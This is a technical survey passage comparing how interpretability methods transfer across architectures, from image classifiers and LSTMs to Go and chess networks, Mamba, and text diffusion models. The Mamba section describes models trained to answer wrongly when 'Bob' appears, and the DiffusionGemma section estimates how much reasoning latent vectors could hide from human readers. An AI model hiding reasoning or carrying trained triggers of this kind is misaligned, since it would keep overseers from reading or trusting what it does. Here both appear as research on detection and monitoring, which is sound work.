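Kerce and Fox's model splits the residual stream but keeps the tokens and the attention heads. Other networks lack a residual stream, text tokens or attention heads entirely. If a method works because of one of these properties, it should also work in other networks with that property, and should fail or need a substitute in networks without it. These comparisons are only rough tests, because the networks also differ in size, training data and how much effort researchers have put into them.

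### Circuits in an image network

InceptionV1 is an image classifier made of convolutional layers, in which each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every location in the image. It has no text tokens, residual stream or attention heads. Even so, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced circuits through it almost two years before Elhage and colleagues published their framework for transformers.

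Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that detect curves. *Curve Detectors* counts ten of them in one early layer. Each prefers curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. To test this, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and these contained curves. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated photographs that activated one neuron until its response faded and the neuron for the next angle responded instead.

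The weights supported the same explanation. A grid of 5 × 5 weights connects each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to a full one. When both detectors respond most to the same angle, the positive weights form a curve at that angle, and when they respond most to opposite angles, the weights are inhibitory. As a final test, the researchers set all the weights by hand to match their explanation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial neurons respond much like the real ones to curves of many sizes and angles.

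Olah and colleagues also followed a circuit for dog heads through four layers. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both. Another neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between those meanings.

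Researchers could study components before they had transformers. In InceptionV1, they could show what a neuron detects as a picture, and ReLU gives each neuron its own axis, as in the MLP layers of a transformer. But a neuron in the middle of the network affects the class scores only through the later layers. Its contribution doesn't remain a separate term in a sum, so direct logit attribution works only for the last layer. Olah and colleagues write that they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

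### Single units in older language networks

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal memory. The most common type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Each unit's memory $C_t$ and output $h_t$ at token $t$ are

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde C_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

where $\tilde C_t$ is new information and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1. The memory is also a sum, but over time instead of over layers, and the forget gate $f_t$ can shrink everything already in it. If $f_t$ is 0.5 for four tokens in a row, only 1/16 of the original content is left.

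Researchers found many readable units in these networks. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found units that track line length, quotation marks and brackets. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) counted about 40 units with a recognisable pattern in a model that reads text one character at a time, including one that responds to contexts likely to precede the ending "-ion". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), one unit of a related network alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews as positive or negative. Using all the units raised this only to 92.88%.

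The most detailed study combined such observations with ablation. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined how a model with 1,300 units chooses between "greet" and "greets" after phrases such as "the boys near the car". They set each unit to zero in turn, and only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences.

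| Subject and noun in between | Whole model | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun ("the boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop of less than 10 points |
| Singular subject, plural noun ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2% | Drop of less than 10 points | 54.2% |

The gates showed that each unit stores the subject's number, mostly closes its input gate so that the next noun can't overwrite that number, and keeps its forget gate open until the verb. Because both units are in the last layer, Lakretz and colleagues could also read the units' weights to the output vocabulary directly. The weights to singular and plural verb forms were clearly separated, as they should be if this explanation is right. This is the same calculation as a neuron's direct effect on the logits in a transformer, but in an LSTM without residual connections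 it works only in the last layer.

Removing either unit hardly affected the network's performance on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Other units also carried grammatical number over short distances, but they just followed the most recent noun. As in transformers, testing only easy examples would not have revealed the components that matter on hard ones.

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) gave a simpler picture by training small networks on an artificial task, mixed sequences of six kinds of brackets. In one network, six of the eight units each counted the open brackets of one kind. Another task required two kinds of brackets to be properly nested, which counting alone can't check, and a network trained on it failed to learn it.

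These studies used a finite vocabulary in much the same way as later work on transformers. Lakretz and colleagues built 600 sentences for each condition from short lists of words, and changed one noun at a time from singular to plural. But an LSTM has no attention pattern that shows which earlier token a piece of information came from. To follow the grammatical number from "boys" to "greet", the researchers had to track the gates at every word in between.

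### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has a residual stream and attention heads but no vocabulary of inputs, because it cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector. In CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021, text descriptions can substitute for the vocabulary. One network turns images into vectors, the other does the same for text, and training brings the vector for an image close to the vector for its caption. Any description can therefore label a direction in the space the two networks share.

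Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the residual stream to split the vector for an image into contributions. Leaving out normalization, the vector is

$$M(I) = P\,z_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} P\,x_i^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} P\,m_\ell$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting vector at the output position, $x_i^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ copies there from patch $i$, $m_\ell$ is the output of an MLP layer, and $P$ maps everything into the shared space. The dot product of $P x_i^{\ell,h}$ with the text vector for "a photo of a dog" measures how much that head and patch contribute to the match. The method is the same as direct logit attribution, except that it uses descriptions instead of tokens.

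Gandelsman and colleagues first used the method to find which layers contribute directly to the output. When they replaced the direct contributions of all MLP layers with averages, the model ViT-L-14 still classified 74.12% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.25% before. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. The MLP layers may still matter a great deal through what they pass to later attention heads, which this test leaves unchanged.

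To label a head, the researchers started with a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. They picked the description whose direction captured the most variation in the head's output across images, removed that direction from the output and the remaining descriptions, and repeated these steps. For one head, the top descriptions were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval". Other heads produced lists of colours, places, numbers of people or letters of the alphabet. The pool limits how good the labels can be, and not every head had a clear theme.

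Waterbirds is a set of pictures designed to mislead classifiers. The background usually matches the type of bird, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to find and remove heads associated with the background, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures from 48% to 73%.

Some versions of CLIP process images with a convolutional network instead of a transformer, and have attention only in a final layer that combines the image locations. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) observes that this leaves few heads for the many concepts CLIP learns, so each head encodes several. The paper therefore splits the output into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head, and compares each contribution with text.

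A vocabulary of outputs doesn't need to consist of words, either. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Each class has a row of weights in the final layer, much like a token's row in the unembedding matrix. If $u_c$ is this row for class $c$ and $J_\ell$ is the average effect of the later layers, then

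$$v_c = J_\ell^\top u_c$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the score for the class.

Murphy and Brostow then compared these directions with the J-lens vectors of language models. They fitted one rotation on fewer than 600 class names and used it to transfer vectors for 120 other classes. Adding the rotated vector for a word to the image classifier's stream raised the matching class above almost all others, and the reverse also worked. In another experiment, they added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the patches of a dog photo, and a model that answers questions about images reported an elephant. The class names still provide a link between words and images, but the classifiers never processed text.

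### Reading moves in Go and chess networks

Networks that play board games have another kind of finite vocabulary. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, gives a score to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. It is a convolutional network with 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and no attention heads. Each block also applies ReLU after adding its output to the stream. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* deals with this by defining a new block output $\tilde f$ such that

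$$x + \tilde f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + f(x)\big)$$

For example, if $x$ is 3 and $f(x)$ is −1, the sum is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so $\tilde f(x)$ is also −1. If $x$ is 1 and $f(x)$ is −4, the sum is −3, which ReLU changes to 0, so $\tilde f(x)$ is −1 instead of −4. With this definition, the final state is a sum of block outputs again.

The study applied the network's output layers to intermediate states, as the logit lens does. The best moves often stood out by layer 10, although the scores as a whole didn't closely resemble the final ones until after layer 30. Channels usually kept the same meaning through the network, and channel 166 resembled the move scores throughout. This is evidence that the lens can work despite a non-linear function on the stream itself, at least if the function often leaves the stream unchanged.

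Passing doesn't correspond to any point on the board, and the weights of the output layer showed that the network stores information about it along the top edge. Go is symmetrical, so rotating the board shouldn't change how good it is to pass. But the output layer's weights for each row implied that the network would be more likely to pass on one of the four rotations of a position. Its probability of passing on that rotation was indeed two to three times as high as on the others.

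The researchers also studied ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A ladder fails if the defender has a stone in its path. Boards are discrete inputs, like text, so two boards that differ only in this stone form a minimal pair. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. Patching a single channel in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability.

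The researchers who studied Leela Zero didn't try to find the whole circuit. Leela Zero has 10,240 parts if each channel in each layer is counted separately, whereas GPT-2 small has a total of 156 heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has even more neurons than Leela Zero has channels, but researchers can start with its heads, which are larger and far fewer.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), the network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and treats each of the 64 squares as a position in a sequence. It calculates the logit of a move from the final vectors at only two squares, the one where the piece starts and the one where it lands.

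This network normalizes the stream after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that a layer reads. Leaving out constant factors, each step is $h' = N(h + F(h))$, where $N$ is the normalization and $F(h)$ is the layer's output, so the outputs of earlier layers are no longer separate terms of a simple sum. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens by setting the outputs $F$ of all later layers to zero but keeping their normalization steps. To measure objectively how good each intermediate readout was, they had the versions that stop at different layers play against each other.

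| Readout after | Playing strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 1 | 609 |
| Layer 6 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,082 |
| Layer 14 | 1,670 |
| Layer 15 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The moves made sense at every depth, but they didn't gradually approach the final choice. Through the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final layer chose a wrong one. With 15 layers, some layers could find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier study's tests for look-ahead on 8,648 such puzzles. They patched individual squares using boards with a small change, such as an extra piece, and removed single attention links. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, so the network represented the later moves and used them. Its separate estimate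 of who would win also favoured the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

Later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and many of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Steering the network away from safe moves recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. This is stronger evidence than the readout alone because it tests the suspected cause by changing it.

### Language models without attention

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models designed to use less computation than transformers on long texts. They have tokens, an unembedding matrix and layers that add to a residual stream, but they carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three methods from transformer research to these models.

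Paulo and colleagues first tested the tuned lens, which they argue depends in principle on only one feature of transformers, residual blocks that normalize their input. Mamba and RWKV also have these blocks. In both models, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Both lenses did worse in Mamba's early layers, where they mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same table for embedding and unembedding. But GPT-2 also shares its table, and its states stopped resembling the input after the first layer, so sharing can't be a complete explanation.

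Paulo and colleagues left open whether the logit lens would suit networks that normalize after each addition. Sandmann and colleagues later showed that an adapted lens can work in such a network, so the lens seems to work under weaker conditions than Paulo and colleagues suggested. The examples all have a running state that later layers usually change without rewriting it in new coordinates.

The second method was steering, which adds a vector to the stream. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of the targeted behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, hardly changed in either. Recurrent models also allow a new kind of steering, in which researchers add a vector to the memory. A vector for "Use French" made RWKV tell its story about dogs in French. But steering the stream and the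 memory together changed behaviour by less than the sum of their separate effects.

For the third test, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and right ones when "Alice" did. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states for easy questions with "Alice", and used them to detect the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". One common type of classifier scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The correct answers were about as easy to detect in Mamba, which has no attention, as in the transformer.

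These methods all work on the residual stream, and none requires attention heads. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit analysis, where heads matter most. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, offer a partial substitute. Each channel of a Mamba layer updates its memory by a linear rule, so its output at token $i$ can be written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens $j$. The weights are

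$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right) B_j$$

Here $B_j$ determines what token $j$ writes to the memory, $C_i$ determines what token $i$ reads from it, and each $A_k$ determines how much of the old memory survives token $k$. For example, if these are all single numbers, $B_j$ and $C_i$ are 1, and half the memory survives each of two tokens, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only a tenth survives one of those tokens, the weight drops to 0.05.

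These weights can be drawn as a map, like the attention pattern of a head, and Ali and colleagues found that such maps scored about as well as those of transformers on standard tests of explanations. The maps are harder to use for circuit analysis because the weight between two tokens depends on every token between them, so there is no direct equivalent of a QK table, which scores two tokens on their own. There are also far too many maps to inspect one by one. A small Mamba model for images has 384 channels per layer, each with several maps, while a comparable transformer has three heads per layer. Attention heads make this analysis easier because they provide a small number of separate routes between tokens.

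### Several residual streams

Some newer transformers keep several residual streams at each position and mix them between layers, a design called hyper-connections. If $x_\ell$ is a matrix with one row for each stream, a layer $F_\ell$ updates it by

$$x_{\ell+1} = H_{\mathrm{res}}\, x_\ell + H_{\mathrm{post}}^\top\, F_\ell\big(H_{\mathrm{pre}}\, x_\ell\big)$$

The matrix $H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into a single input vector for the layer, $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams' existing contents. With one stream and all three matrices set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. In one version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the entries of $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ can't be negative, and every row and column adds up to 1. This keeps repeated mixing from making the streams grow without limit.

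The layers still add to the streams, so the final state is still a sum. If a researcher holds the mixing matrices at their values from one run, the output of layer $\ell$ appears in the last state as

$$H_{\mathrm{res}}^{(L-1)} \cdots H_{\mathrm{res}}^{(\ell+1)}\, H_{\mathrm{post}}^{(\ell)\top}\, F_\ell$$

Direct logit attribution therefore remains possible in principle, but a layer's contribution spreads across the streams before it reaches the output. Suppose there are two streams, and each layer passes 90% of a stream to itself and 10% to the other. If a layer writes a vector only to the first stream, then after ten more layers about 55% of the vector is in the first stream and 45% is in the second. A lens or a patch applied to only one stream would miss about half of it.

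In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released the first public pretrained model of the constrained version of this design. It has 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. To test whether the streams do different things, they set two of them to zero at one layer, measured how much the predictions changed, and then restored one of the two. The table shows how much of that change each restoration reversed on average, for two of the six pairs.

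| Streams removed | Stream restored | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 80.6% |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 82.4% |

Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other, while stream 3 was more useful than stream 1. Similarity measures alone didn't reveal this difference. As with ablation in ordinary transformers, some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves.

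Peng and colleagues also patched streams between prompts that differed in one word. Streams 0 and 2 affected the predictions most, and stream 2 continued to affect them well into the middle layers. Activation patching therefore still works with several streams, as long as the researcher treats each one separately.

### Vectors passed between steps

When an ordinary language model reasons in writing, it chooses one token at each step, and anyone can read the result. In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens. These vectors could represent several possibilities at once, none of which would appear in writing.

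DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, does some of this. It repeatedly improves a whole block of text instead of writing from left to right. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes how the model starts with up to 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144. At each step, the model keeps the predictions it is confident about and replaces the rest with new random tokens, until the block is readable text.

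It also passes on a vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, give the formula as

$$s = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at that position and $e_v$ is the token's embedding. If the model gives "Paris" 60% and "Tokyo" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "Paris" plus 0.4 times that of "Tokyo". An ordinary model would have to choose one.

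Engels and colleagues estimated how much reasoning this could hide using opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. If nobody can read the vectors, the depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If people can read them, it is only 1.1 times as large. The 28.6 figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model they studied usually stops after 12 to 16.

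They tested this by rebuilding each vector so that it carried information about only a few tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final text at the same position or nearby. Many of the eight most likely tokens were harder to interpret, because the model was often so sure of the first that the others were arbitrary.

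The result depends on the model building these vectors as averages of token embeddings, which makes the vocabulary part of their definition. Engels and colleagues warn that future models designed or trained differently might pass on vectors that don't correspond to words. A finite vocabulary helps here only because the developers kept it as a step between rounds of calculation.

Diffusion models also weaken one advantage of minimal pairs. In GPT-2, swapping a word leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged. In DiffusionGemma, the positions in a block use information from both directions, and any of them can change at the next denoising step, so a researcher has to trace the effects of a swap across steps as well as layers.

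Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used sparse autoencoders to track features for topic, sentiment and style in four other diffusion models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream and used a logit lens adapted to diffusion to help choose the layers. In the smaller MDLM model, half of the change in the topic features had happened after 2% of the denoising steps, while the sentiment features took until 23% to reach the same point. In DREAM, the changes came in the last quarter of the steps. Steering each feature mainly while it was forming balanced control and fluency better than steering equally at every step.

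### Open weights, shared code and one dominant architecture

The architecture may explain less of the progress in interpreting transformers than researchers think. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, other organisations released many similar models, and researchers shared programs for recording and replacing internal values. Because nearly all language models were transformers, researchers could try a method written for one model on another with few changes. With the same resources, they might have made similar progress on another kind of network.

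Several of the studies above support this. Paulo and colleagues got quick results on Mamba and RWKV partly because they could download strong models and reuse existing code with slight changes. The Go researchers chose Leela Zero because DeepMind had not released its own networks, and they used patching methods developed for GPT-2. Peng and colleagues had to train their own model, which answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so they couldn't measure how well correct answers were recovered, as Meng and colleagues had done in GPT-2 XL.

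A dominant architecture also makes it easier for researchers to build on each other's findings. After researchers described induction heads in one small model, others could look for them in dozens of larger ones. By contrast, the explanation of a number unit in an LSTM became less useful when the field stopped using LSTMs.

In the following examples, the network's properties explain which methods worked, and the availability of its weights does not. Lakretz and colleagues studied a model that others had made public, but they still had no way to read its first layer as words or split its predictions among layers. The logit lens worked in Leela Zero, which shares neither training data nor layer type with GPT-2, because Leela Zero has a running state and an output layer that can read it. Labeling the heads of CLIP required a residual stream and a shared space with text.

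The two explanations also overlap. A single program can record the residual stream of many models because they all have one, so the architecture made the software easier to share. Companies adopted transformers mainly because they performed well and trained efficiently, and the benefit for interpretability was a side effect. A fair test would compare two equally capable open models that differ in one property, with researchers putting the same effort into each. Judging by the comparisons so far, open models and shared code seem to have greatly affected how fast the research went and how many people could take part, while the properties seem to have determined which questions researchers could answer with a single run or a simple intervention.

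The table lists the networks by property. "Output labels" are the items that a researcher can use to read a vector inside the network.

| Network | Discrete input | Residual stream | Attention heads | Output labels | Methods that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | No | No | No | Classes, last layer only | Images that activate a neuron; reading weights; rebuilding neurons by hand |
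| LSTMs | Words or characters | No, but memory adds up over time | No | Tokens, last layer only | Ablating units; tracking gates; reading output weights |
| CLIP vision transformers | No | Yes | Yes | Text descriptions | Splitting the output by head and patch; removing heads |
| ImageNet vision transformers | No | Yes | Yes | 1,000 classes | Jacobian lens; steering |
| Leela Zero | Stones on a board | Yes, with ReLU after each addition | No | 362 moves | Logit lens; patching; reading output weights |
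| Leela Chess Zero | Pieces on a board | Yes, normalized after each addition | Yes | Moves | Adapted logit lens; patching; ablating attention links; steering |
| Mamba and RWKV | Tokens | Yes | No | Tokens | Logit and tuned lens; steering; classifiers on internal states |
| Transformer with hyper-connections | Tokens | Four, mixed between layers | Yes | Tokens | Patching; removing and restoring streams |
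| Text diffusion models | Tokens | Yes | Yes | Tokens | Reducing vectors to a few tokens; sparse autoencoders; steering |
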